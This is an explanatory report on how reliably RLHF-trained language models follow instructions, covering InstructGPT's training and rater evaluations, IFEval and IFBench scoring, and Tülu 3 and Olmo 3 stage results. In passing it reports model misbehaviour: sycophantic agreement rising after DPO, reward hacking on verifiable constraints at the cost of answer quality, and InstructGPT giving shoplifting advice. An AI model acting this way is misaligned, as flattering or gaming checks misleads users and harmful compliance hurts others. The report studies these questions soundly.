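# How reliably RLHF-trained language models follow instructions, from InstructGPT to 2026

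## What it means for a model to follow an instruction

Instruction following is a language model's ability to perform the task a written request names and respect any limits the request sets on length, format, content or tone. Language models are programs that continue text, and people now use them as assistants, for programming and for research, mostly by typing what they want in ordinary language. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT specifically to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the model and the method behind it, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's choices between answers steer the training. Tests of instruction following have multiplied since, and *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025)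 surveys 36 of them.

An instruction is a request in ordinary language about what the model should do or how its answer should look. Many instructions contain several constraints, which are requirements that a grader can check one at a time, such as "use at most 50 words". An output complies with an instruction or constraint if a stated grader judges that the output satisfies it. The definition includes the grader because two graders can disagree about the same output.

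### From predicting text to answering requests

Developers first pretrain a model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), adjusting its parameters so that it predicts each next token better. The result is a base model, which treats an instruction as text to complete, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, explains. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, shows the base model GPT-3 responding to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences" with four more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a sensible continuation, since the prompt could easily appear in a list of exercises. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, similarly said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 produces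 what would plausibly come next on a random webpage.

GPT-3's failures to follow instructions did not come mainly from a lack of knowledge, since it did better when researchers put a few well-chosen examples before the request, without changing its parameters. OpenAI described the later training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, and said this training used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. Some researchers go further and argue that such training mostly adjusts format and style, a view that *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) calls the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis.

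The first remedy is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect instructions paired with good answers and continue next-token training on those pairs, so that an answer becomes the most likely continuation of a request. InstructGPT's training set had about 13,000 prompts, while current sets often have millions. The model learns to imitate good answers, but the data doesn't compare them with slightly worse ones.

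Preference training teaches a model from comparisons between answers. In RLHF, people rank several answers to the same request, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Both methods use preferences between whole answers, so if raters prefer a warm, vivid answer that runs three words over the limit to a dull one that keeps to it, training on their choice reinforces exceeding the limit.

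Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a stricter test of whether a model followed an instruction. A program checks the output, for instance by counting its words, and the reward doesn't depend on anyone's taste. The method only works where someone can write such a program.

### What "RLHF-trained" covers in 2026

Few current assistants are trained with the 2022 recipe alone. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the usual ingredients of modern post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, shows most clearly how they combine, because the institute published the data and the intermediate versions along with the finished models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version that answers without a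 reasoning trace was trained on about 2.2 million demonstrations, 260,000 preference pairs and 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts.

Humans did not choose the preferred answers in much of that preference data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 of the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a very small model of the same family. The base model also learned from more than web text, since Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they deliberately included instruction data in a late phase of its training.

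The Olmo models' scores after each training stage show why it matters which stage is responsible when a failure is blamed on RLHF. On IFEval, a test whose constraints a program can check, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 83.9 after supervised fine-tuning, 80.6 after DPO, 89.0 after reinforcement learning and 93.8 after a longer run of it. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares whole answers, the same four versions scored 69.1, 78.6, 74.2 and 69.1. DPO therefore improved the answers in the judge's view while making them slightly less compliant, and the reinforcement learning that followed reversed both effects. The smaller reasoning model's IFEval score also fell after DPO. Demonstrations have a large effect too. In an experiment on an earlier Olmo model, adding up to 100,000 examples with precise constraints to the fine-tuning data raised the IFEval score from 35.7 to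 70.4, before any preference training.

When a model's intermediate versions are published, researchers can sometimes trace a behavior to the training stage that produced it. In the study of sycophantic agreement, the rate of such agreement in Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model more than doubled after DPO and stayed elevated through RLVR. For most commercial models, outsiders can test only the final version. Attributing a failure to RLHF is then usually a guess, because the failure could come from any part of the training pipeline.

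### One request, three graders

Suppose a user asks a model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and sets three constraints: use at most 50 words, do not use the word "rocket", and use only ideas that a six-year-old would understand. The model returns this:

> In 1969, three astronauts flew to the Moon. Two of them climbed down a ladder and walked on the dusty ground. They bounced when they walked, because gravity is weaker there. They picked up some rocks, took lots of pictures, and then flew all the way home to splash down in the sea.

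A human rater can judge all three constraints, as well as whether the explanation is true and pleasant to read. The rater will probably pass the answer on length, because it looks short and few people count. Raters may disagree about "gravity". InstructGPT's raters answered a yes-or-no question about whether each output satisfied the constraints in the instruction. Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The raters also had not written the requests, so they were grading against their own reading of what somebody else wanted.

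A checker, a short program written for one type of constraint, counts 53 words and fails the answer on length. It finds no "rocket" and passes the answer on the second constraint. It cannot check the third unless its author substitutes something countable, such as a list of easy words. Its results are exact, repeatable and take little compute, but they cover only what it computes. The word "moon" repeated fifty times would pass both checks. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own test, which marks constraints but not the quality of the content. An exact check can also fail an answer for something users would forgive. In an example from *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), an answer that opens with "Sure, here is the answer:" before correctly formatted data fails IFEval's strict marking but passes its loose marking.

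The third option is a judge model, a language model that receives the request, the answer and often a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria. It can assess all three constraints, including the one about six-year-olds, for thousands of answers at little cost. But it generates its word count as it does any other text, so the count may be wrong. The error can be large. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an experiment with ten instructions per task in which a judge model passed 65.7% of the answers and a program passed 21.3%.

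None of the three graders can establish why an output complies. A model that had never received the ban on "rocket" might well have avoided the word anyway. *DIAL* (2026) measured how often this happens by removing the instructions from IFEval's prompts, and models still passed about 10% of the tasks. A low score on such a test therefore overstates how much effect the instructions had.

### Two ways to count

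Once a grader has marked each constraint, there are two common ways to combine the marks. The instruction-level rate is the share of constraints the model satisfies across all tasks. The task-level rate is the share of tasks in which the model satisfies every constraint. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced IFEval, reports both and calls the task-level rate "prompt-level".

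Take ten requests like the one above, on ten topics, each with the same three constraints.

| Task | At most 50 words | No "rocket" | Suits a six-year-old | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 7 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 8 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
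| 9 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 10 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Satisfied | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The model satisfied 24 of 30 constraints, an instruction-level rate of 80%. Its task-level rate was only 40% because the six misses were in six different tasks. If all six had been in two tasks, both rates would have been 80%. If every task has *n* constraints and the model misses a share *f* of all constraints, the task-level rate is between 1 − *nf* (or zero, if that is negative) and 1 − *f*.

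If a model meets each of a task's *n* constraints independently with probability *p*, the expected task-level rate, the share of tasks in which it meets all of them, is *p* to the power *n*. Three constraints at 80% give a task-level rate of 51%. Ten at 95% give 60%, so a model can look nearly perfect when scored by constraint and mediocre when scored by task. The task-level rate is the better measure when one missed constraint makes the output unusable, for example when another program has to process it.

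### Average compliance and reliability

Both rates are averages over a fixed set of tasks, often with one answer per task. Reliability, by contrast, is how consistently a model complies across repeated runs, wordings and situations. Repeated runs differ because the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. A different token early on can change the rest of the answer.

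Two hypothetical models could each comply 90% of the time but fail in different ways. Model A complies on every run of nine tasks out of ten and never on the tenth, while Model B has a 90% chance of complying on each run of any task. If each task is run ten times and passes only when the model complies on all ten runs, A scores 90% and B about 35%. Users of A can learn which kind of request to avoid. B's failures aren't limited to one kind of request, but its users can try again if something catches the bad answers.

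Real models fall between these cases. Dong and colleagues first ran IFEval with the most likely token chosen at every step, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, passed 87.6% of the tasks. They then drew ten answers to each task at random, and the model passed all ten times on 71.0%. If it behaved like Model B, that figure would be near 27%, so its failures cluster in particular tasks. But on at least 16.6% of the tasks, the model passed the first run and failed at least one of the ten random draws. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger model, passed 92.1% of the tasks in the first run and passed all ten times on 85.6%.

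A model that fails to follow an instruction may still be able to follow it on another attempt. Dong and colleagues found more evidence of this than of inability when they drew several answers to each prompt and used a program to find one that passed. On a harder test, which credits a task only if the model handles ten slightly different versions of it, the small Qwen3-4B with three attempts per version scored higher than Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with one. The smaller model could produce compliant answers, but often didn't on a single attempt.

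It is harder to show that a model cannot follow an instruction. A model that complies on one run in ten has about a one in eight chance of failing twenty runs in a row. Even a model that fails on every run may comply when the prompt is reworded or includes an example, as GPT-3 often did. One answer per task is not enough to distinguish the two kinds of failure.

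## What InstructGPT measured with human raters

OpenAI evaluated InstructGPT mainly by paying people to judge its answers. The raters compared its answers with other models' answers to show which they preferred, and marked whether each answer satisfied the constraints in the request. Ouyang and colleagues give exact figures for preference but only a chart for compliance with constraints, so the paper's best-known numbers are weaker evidence about instruction following than they appear.

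### Turning rankings into a reward

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked sets of answers and wrote some answers themselves. The researchers used 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings as a rough cutoff, so they were partly selecting people who shared their judgment.

The contractors also wrote most of the first prompts, because users of the original GPT-3 rarely gave it instructions. OpenAI trained an early model on this material and released it in early 2021 in the Playground, its web page for trying out models. Playground users then supplied most of the prompts for the later stages.

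| Training stage | Prompts | Written by contractors | From customers | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A model answer |
| Comparisons | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

About 26% of the comparison prompts contained an explicit constraint, leaving aside the few that concerned safety.

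The first stage was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations. In the second, a contractor ranked between 4 and 9 answers to one prompt. A ranking of *K* answers yields *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that the researchers altered to output a single number. It learned from the pairs by minimizing this loss:

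loss(θ) = −(1/P) · E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

θ stands for the reward model's parameters, x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer the contractor ranked higher and y⁻ the one ranked lower. The reward model's score for an answer is r(x, y). E is the average over the comparisons in the dataset, and P is the number of pairs from the prompt. Dividing by P keeps a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. The function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) converts the difference d between two scores into the model's estimate of the probability that a rater prefers y⁺.

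If the reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, it predicts a 73% chance that a rater will prefer the first. The pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the rater preferred the first answer and 1.31 if the rater preferred the second. Because the loss depends only on the difference between scores, the researchers could shift all the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

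In the third stage, an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model to earn higher scores for its answers to customers' prompts. The quantity it maximized was:

objective(φ) = E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ · E′[ log π(z) ]

The language model has parameters φ and gives answer y probability π(y|x) after prompt x. The supervised model that this stage started from gives the same answer probability π₀(y|x). E averages over prompts and the model's own answers, and E′ averages over passages z from GPT-3's pretraining data. The numbers β and γ weight the two additions to the reward.

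The first addition is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It keeps the model near its starting point, because a model that drifts too far can produce answers that the reward model overrates. The researchers set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.02, which is small. A 50-token answer loses one point of reward only when its tokens have become, on average, 2.7 times as likely as they were at the start. Raters gave poor marks to models trained with β at 0 or at 2.

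The second addition, with γ set to 27.8, rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text from its pretraining data. Models trained without it got worse at several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation, and raising β a hundredfold did not restore their performance. Including the pretraining text recovered most of the loss and barely changed the raters' preferences. The name InstructGPT refers to the version trained with this addition.

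Neither formula has a term for compliance, which could affect the training only through the contractors' rankings.

### What the raters preferred

The researchers tested the models on 3,196 prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Half of the prompts were under 50 tokens. Raters scored the quality of each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it. The main measure was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred a model's answer to the baseline's. The baseline was the 175-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations alone, which performed near the middle of the models tested.

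Raters scored GPT-3's outputs lowest. Putting worked examples before the request (a few-shot prompt) improved them, supervised fine-tuning improved them further, and reinforcement learning gave the best results. In direct comparisons, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT over GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of cases and over GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt in 71 ± 4%. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

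The 71% figure is the more informative of the two. GPT-3 without examples often failed to attempt the task, as with the moon landing request, so a model could beat it just by attempting an answer. Two of the researchers spent only an hour each looking for good examples for the few-shot prompt, and the team kept the set that gave GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model. A better prompt might have narrowed the gap further.

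The test prompts could also have favored InstructGPT, because customers had written them for an earlier InstructGPT model. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results changed little. A second group of raters, who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group.

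The researchers also fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language-processing tasks with written instructions, using about a million examples from each. The tasks include classifying a review and answering a question about a passage. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 model 79 ± 4% of the time. The FLAN and T0 models did roughly as well as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt and worse than the model trained on about 13,000 demonstrations.

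The researchers attribute this result partly to public datasets favoring tasks that are easy to grade automatically, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The researchers also suspect that the public datasets lack variety. The comparison used prompts from the same source as InstructGPT's training prompts. It is therefore good evidence about what OpenAI's customers needed in 2021, but much weaker evidence about which model would better follow an unfamiliar instruction.

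The published ratings are also for models similar, but not identical, to the InstructGPT models that customers could use. According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, the customer models learned from the same human feedback but by a "slightly different" method.

### How far the raters agreed

The second group of raters agreed with each other on 77.3 ± 1.3% of comparisons, compared with about 73% for the contractors who produced the training data. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates high given the difficulty of the task, and an earlier OpenAI project on summaries had found about the same agreement between researchers. Still, another rater would have disagreed on roughly a quarter of comparisons. Most comparisons had only one labeler, to save money, so the data usually didn't show which verdicts another rater would dispute.

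To test whether the reward model had merely learned the tastes of particular people, the researchers divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4 ± 0.4% of the time and those of contractors in the fifth group 69.6 ± 0.9% of the time. The drop is small, and both figures are close to the rate at which contractors agreed with each other.

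The raters could not see what a customer wanted the answer for, and they marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts. Adding raters from the same pool would have made the averages steadier but would not have supplied the missing context.

### The missing compliance rate

Raters answered a yes-or-no question about constraints, such as a request to use two paragraphs or fewer, and another about whether the output "fails to follow the correct instruction / task". Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on both.

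The InstructGPT paper doesn't print the rates at which models followed constraints. Its main chart combines models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and the paper attributes this to the size of the datasets. An appendix charts the results by model size, also without printed values. OpenAI's announcement gave numbers for two other questions, including whether the language suited a customer assistant (81.1% of GPT-3's answers and 90.2% of InstructGPT's), but none for constraints.

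In the chart in the conference version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues label the axis for following explicit constraints only up to 0.5, while the axis for attempting the correct instruction goes up to 0.75. This suggests that even the best group of models satisfied explicit constraints in not much more than half of the cases. However, the paper doesn't specify whether those cases include prompts without any constraint. If they do, the rate for prompts that had one could be considerably higher. It is therefore safe to conclude only that compliance rose, since the size of the increase is unstated and the resulting level is uncertain.

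A pooled rate is also a poor guide to any one model. A small model that usually misses a length limit and a large one that usually keeps to it could produce the same average as three mediocre models. The best-known comparisons mostly concern the largest InstructGPT, so a reader can't combine them with the pooled rate to learn how often the answers raters preferred from that model also followed instructions.

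Some tasks, such as summarizing a text, require the model to use only information in the prompt. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 invented information in 41.4% of its answers to such tasks and InstructGPT in 17.2%, though the paper gives 21% for InstructGPT. Models trained only on demonstrations did so in 7.8%. Raters preferred InstructGPT to those models overall, even though it broke this requirement more than twice as often.

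### Why a preferred answer may not comply

A rater comparing two answers reduces everything they noticed to one choice. They may prefer an answer because it is clearer, even if it misses the constraints, and one answer wins even when both miss them. A win rate of 85% is therefore compatible with a wide range of compliance rates.

OpenAI's instructions to raters widened the gap in some respects. They defined a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention, and their examples included "Answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it." This is sensible for an assistant, but it lets raters reward answers that depart from the literal request. Contractors also put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but in the final evaluation they were to give more weight to truth and avoiding harm on most tasks. An answer could therefore win for reasons that had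 little to do with following the instruction.

A later study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), supports the worry. It found that overall preference scores cover many kinds of error but give too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. In experiments that varied how assertive and complex the answers were, people preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted their judgments about errors. The study also found preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive as a result.

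*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) explains this by suggesting that when an answer has both strengths and weaknesses, raters base their judgment on whichever aspect is most noticeable. The paper recommends asking for separate ratings of each aspect. OpenAI did this when it asked raters about constraints, so the unpublished rate from that question would have been more useful here than another win rate.

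It is easy to construct cases in which the more appealing answer is not the one that follows the instruction. For *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), Zeng, Yu and colleagues assembled 419 pairs of answers by hand. One answer in each pair follows the instruction, and the other departs from it but may be more appealing in some way, such as having a more engaging tone. They built the set to test models that judge answers, and even the best judges had substantial room for improvement. The pairs show that a grader who rewards appeal can pick the wrong answer, but not how often human raters do so.

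Compliance alone isn't a satisfactory measure either. One of the sample prompts in the InstructGPT paper supplies a news passage about unemployment and asks for one positive and one negative trend. Each must be a bullet point that begins with a dash and a capital letter and ends with a period. InstructGPT's two bullets satisfy all of these formatting constraints. But the first offers as a positive trend that recent job gains were greater than in prior months, when the passage says that the gains had slowed. A program checking the format would pass it. (The contractor's demonstration has a slip too, giving 860,000 jobless claims where the passage has 866,000.)

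How to weigh meeting a constraint against the overall quality of an answer is partly a matter of choice. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, notes that it isn't clear in advance whether a poor answer that meets a constraint is better than a good answer that misses it. It avoids the problem by taking all the answers to a given prompt from the same model, so that they would be of similar quality. It also drops the strictest word-level constraints, such as starting each successive word with the next letter of the alphabet, because these degraded the answers too much.

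RLHF as OpenAI practiced it in 2022 risked overlooking constraints, but by 2026 the opposite trade-off had appeared. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) scored frontier models separately on whether they satisfied the constraints and on how well they answered the underlying request. Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. All the models answered well when the request came without constraints, and adding constraints lowered quality most in the models that were best at satisfying them. One would expect this pattern from RLVR when the program checks only the constraints, but the models also differ in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't prove that the training caused the loss.

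### Where InstructGPT failed

Ouyang and colleagues describe several kinds of mistake they noticed while using the largest InstructGPT model. They chose the prompts to illustrate the mistakes and did not measure how common they were.

When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT wrote that there were many theories, and that some experts believed a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspect that it accepted the false premise because few training prompts contained one. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed factors such as the cannonball's weight. The researchers suspect that this hedging came partly from their instructions to contractors, which told them to reward humility about what one knows. Contractors may have favored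 hedged answers as a result, and the reward model may have learned the same preference. If so, preference training created this failure. Later tests, described below, measure how hard it is for models to set aside trained habits.

Performance also fell when a request combined several constraints, as in "list 10 movies made in the 1930's set in France", or asked for a summary with an exact number of sentences. Ouyang and colleagues don't explain either failure. Some decline is expected with several constraints, because each one is another chance to fail, but without counts we can't tell whether InstructGPT did worse than that. Later studies have tested requests with far more constraints.

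InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages, which made up a tiny part of its training data. It wrote a story about a time-traveling frog in French when a French prompt explicitly asked for French, but it answered a similar Swedish prompt mostly in English. The Swedish prompt didn't name a language, presumably because its author thought the choice was obvious, so a grader who checked only stated constraints would have found nothing wrong with the English reply.

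Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps InstructGPT's greatest limitation is that it follows instructions in most cases, even when doing so could cause harm. They attribute this to putting helpfulness first during training. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a list of similar questions, while InstructGPT suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that models trained to follow instructions may be easier to misuse, and said that such models would have to learn to refuse some requests.

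In an experiment on offensive language, the researchers gave models the beginnings of sentences, many of them already toxic, and asked for a continuation. They requested polite, respectful and unbiased language in one condition, maximally biased and offensive language in another, and gave no instruction in a third. A program called Perspective API scored the continuations, with higher scores for more toxic text.

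| 175-billion-parameter model | Told to be respectful | No instruction | Told to be offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.233 | 0.231 | 0.285 |
| InstructGPT | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, the two models were almost equally toxic. Changing the instruction changed GPT-3's toxicity score by 0.05 and InstructGPT's by 0.20, and most of the additional change was toward higher toxicity. Each model is compared with itself and a program does the scoring, so a rater preference for InstructGPT's style can't explain the difference. For this one kind of instruction, the difference is therefore clearer evidence of compliance than the win rates.

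## IFEval and IFBench, tests that a program can mark

InstructGPT's raters had to read every answer to decide whether it met the constraints, so their results were expensive to collect and hard for others to reproduce. In November 2023, Google researchers released IFEval, a test made up only of constraints that a short program can check. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most popular test of its kind. Because it was popular, developers began training models on the same kinds of constraints, which made its scores harder to interpret.

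### How IFEval marks an answer

IFEval has 25 types of constraint in nine groups, such as keywords, length, format, letter case and punctuation. Each type is a template, and many have blanks, so the same template can set a limit of 50 words in one prompt and 500 in another. The researchers chose types they thought were either common in practice or easy to check. People do ask for answers in a particular language, but they rarely ask for an entire answer inside double quotation marks, which a program can check easily.

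*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* describes how researchers built the 541 prompts by attaching one to three randomly chosen constraints to a simple request such as "write an essay". They removed combinations that a language model flagged as illogical, which could include five paragraphs in under 20 words. They then used a language model to reword the prompts, so that a model couldn't do well just by knowing one phrasing of each constraint. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

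Some of the resulting prompts are very easy to satisfy. In one, the model has to say who built the first artificial ice rink, giving the name, location and year, in less than 487 words. The sample answer is about ten words long, and almost any sensible answer would pass.

Strict marking checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it, so an answer can fail on a technicality. For example, if a prompt says to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the answer fails because the asterisks that produce bold text break the exact match.

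Loose marking runs the checker on eight versions of the answer and passes the answer if any version passes. The versions are the unedited answer and every combination of three edits: removing the asterisks, removing the first line (in case it is something like "Sure, here it is:") and removing the last line (in case it is "Hope it helps."). The email about the cake fails strict marking but passes loose marking.

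Loose marking can also pass an answer that should fail. For example, a 53-word answer breaks a 50-word limit but passes if loose marking deletes its six-word first line. The researchers therefore recommend loose marking only as a complement to strict marking.

When tested in November 2023 under strict marking, GPT-4 satisfied every constraint in 76.89% of prompts and met 83.57% of individual constraints. Loose marking raised the first figure to 79.30%, a difference of 13 prompts. GPT-4's score therefore depended more on whether prompts or constraints were counted than on whether marking was strict or loose. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, satisfied every constraint in 43.07% of prompts under strict marking and 46.95% under loose marking.

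### From 77% to saturation

Pyatkin and colleagues said in 2025 that IFEval was saturated, meaning that so many models scored near the top that the test no longer separated them. They reported that many leading models, some as small as 2 billion parameters, scored above 80%.

Models with nearly equal IFEval scores can differ widely on another test of instruction following. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) measured a task-level rate on IFEval, under strict marking, of 79.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 79.7% for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. On SysBench, which tests whether models follow standing instructions from an application's developer, GPT-4o scored 80.2 and Tülu 3 scored 48.9.

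IFEval scores kept rising, reaching 93.8 for Olmo 3's larger reasoning model at the end of 2025. By October 2026, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* was training on IFEval's constraints and measuring the results on other tests.

Developers had been training on such material for some time. Pyatkin and colleagues cite the technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, a 2024 NVIDIA model, which describes making training data by combining synthetic requests with constraints from IFEval's list. A high IFEval score could therefore mean that a model follows instructions well in general, or only that it has practiced the 25 types of constraint on that list.

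### Fifty-eight new constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to tell these possibilities apart. They collected 58 new types of constraint, some from people who use language models and some they wrote themselves to test particular skills. They kept only constraints that a short Python program can check. The requests came from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, so that models could not have seen them in training. Human annotators checked that each constraint made sense with its request. The test has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each and uses the same strict and loose marking as IFEval.

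| Kind of constraint | Example from IFEval | Example from IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Avoid certain words | Alternate between words with odd and even numbers of syllables |
| Sentences | Use at most a given number of sentences | Make each sentence a fixed number of words longer than the last |
| Format | Put a title in double angular brackets | Nest brackets at least five levels deep |
| Counting | Use a word a given number of times | Use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times |

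GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50% on IFBench. Leading models did well on IFEval at the time, although the two tests have the same design.

### Did models overfit, or is IFBench harder?

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval, meaning they had learned its particular constraints without learning to follow constraints in general. The gap in scores doesn't establish this, because the researchers also deliberately included harder constraints in IFBench. Writing with only prime-length words, or fitting in ten palindromes of at least five letters, would be difficult for a careful person with plenty of time.

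GPT-4's original IFEval result suggests that much of the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores comes from IFBench being harder. Google's researchers collected GPT-4's answers in the month they published IFEval, so OpenAI could not have trained the model on the published prompts, yet it passed 77% of them. Newer and stronger models failed more than half of IFBench.

Results within IFBench also vary a lot. A version of Tülu 3 trained on demonstrations and preferences scored 45.3% on IFBench's counting constraints, 35.2% on format, 13.3% on sentences and 7.0% on words. All of these constraints were supposed to be unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain why the model scored six times as high on one group as on another. Some constraints also depend on definitions that the prompt leaves out. For example, to check a limit on "stop words" (very common words such as "the"), the checker has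 to use a particular list, which the model isn't given.

The formatting scores are better evidence of overfitting. The same version of Tülu 3 scored 94.2% on IFEval's main group of format constraints, but 35.2% on IFBench's. Some of the new format constraints are fiddly, but others only require an emoji at the end of every sentence or a particular symbol in place of bullet points. These don't seem much harder than IFEval's titles and highlighted sections, which suggests that the model scored higher on IFEval because its training had covered similar constraints.

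Pyatkin and colleagues also ran an experiment that kept the test's difficulty constant. They trained models on IFEval's own constraint types but varied the numbers in the blanks. In one condition, the training prompts had limits of 20 to 40 sentences and the test had limits of 1 to 20. These models consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range, so training on one range evidently doesn't fully teach a model to handle another. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's did about as well as those trained on the test's range alone, and often better.

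So models had probably overfitted to IFEval to some extent, and IFBench is also harder. To measure how much each contributes to the lower scores on IFBench, someone would need to write new constraints as easy as IFEval's and see how far scores fall.

### Scores in 2026

IFBench lasted about a year as a test of frontier models. On June 16, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent AI testing company, removed IFBench from its main index because it no longer distinguished frontier models well enough, though the company still tests new models on it. Grok 4.3 on its medium setting leads the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and the open-weight MiniMax-M3, both with 82.9%. The leaderboard is undated, but the same page lists a later version of the index than June's, so it comes from the second half of 2026.

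The order of these three models means little. Artificial Analysis asks each model 294 questions five times and averages the results, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so a lead of 0.4 percentage points is about six answers out of 1,470.

It is also unclear how much of the rise from below 50% comes from better instruction following in general. Along with IFBench, Pyatkin and colleagues released 29 other constraint types for training, which they describe as separate from the test. But one of them, which requires a keyword at a given position in a given sentence, also appears in IFBench in nearly identical words. Several others are easier versions of test constraints, such as one that requires a single palindrome where the test requires ten. Training on these constraints therefore gives a model some practice for IFBench, even without training on the test itself.

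### What each training stage added to Tülu 3

The Allen Institute for AI published the intermediate versions of Tülu 3, so Pyatkin and colleagues could test the 8-billion-parameter model after each training stage. They also gave the preference-trained version a different kind of further training, in which the only reward came from programs that check whether a response follows its instructions. The last row of the table shows the result.

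| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After demonstrations | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| After preference training (DPO) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After RLVR (the released model) | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| Preference-trained version, then trained only on checkers | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

Peng and colleagues tested the first and third versions themselves and got 71.7 and 82.8 on IFEval with loose task-level marking. These results support the earlier figures.

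In one model family, preference training raised IFEval scores by 8.3 points and IFBench scores by 4.8. In Olmo 3, it slightly lowered IFEval scores. Its effect on compliance therefore seems to depend on the preferences and the model's starting point, so generalizing from either family would be a mistake. In both families, preference training greatly raised scores on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model grades the responses.

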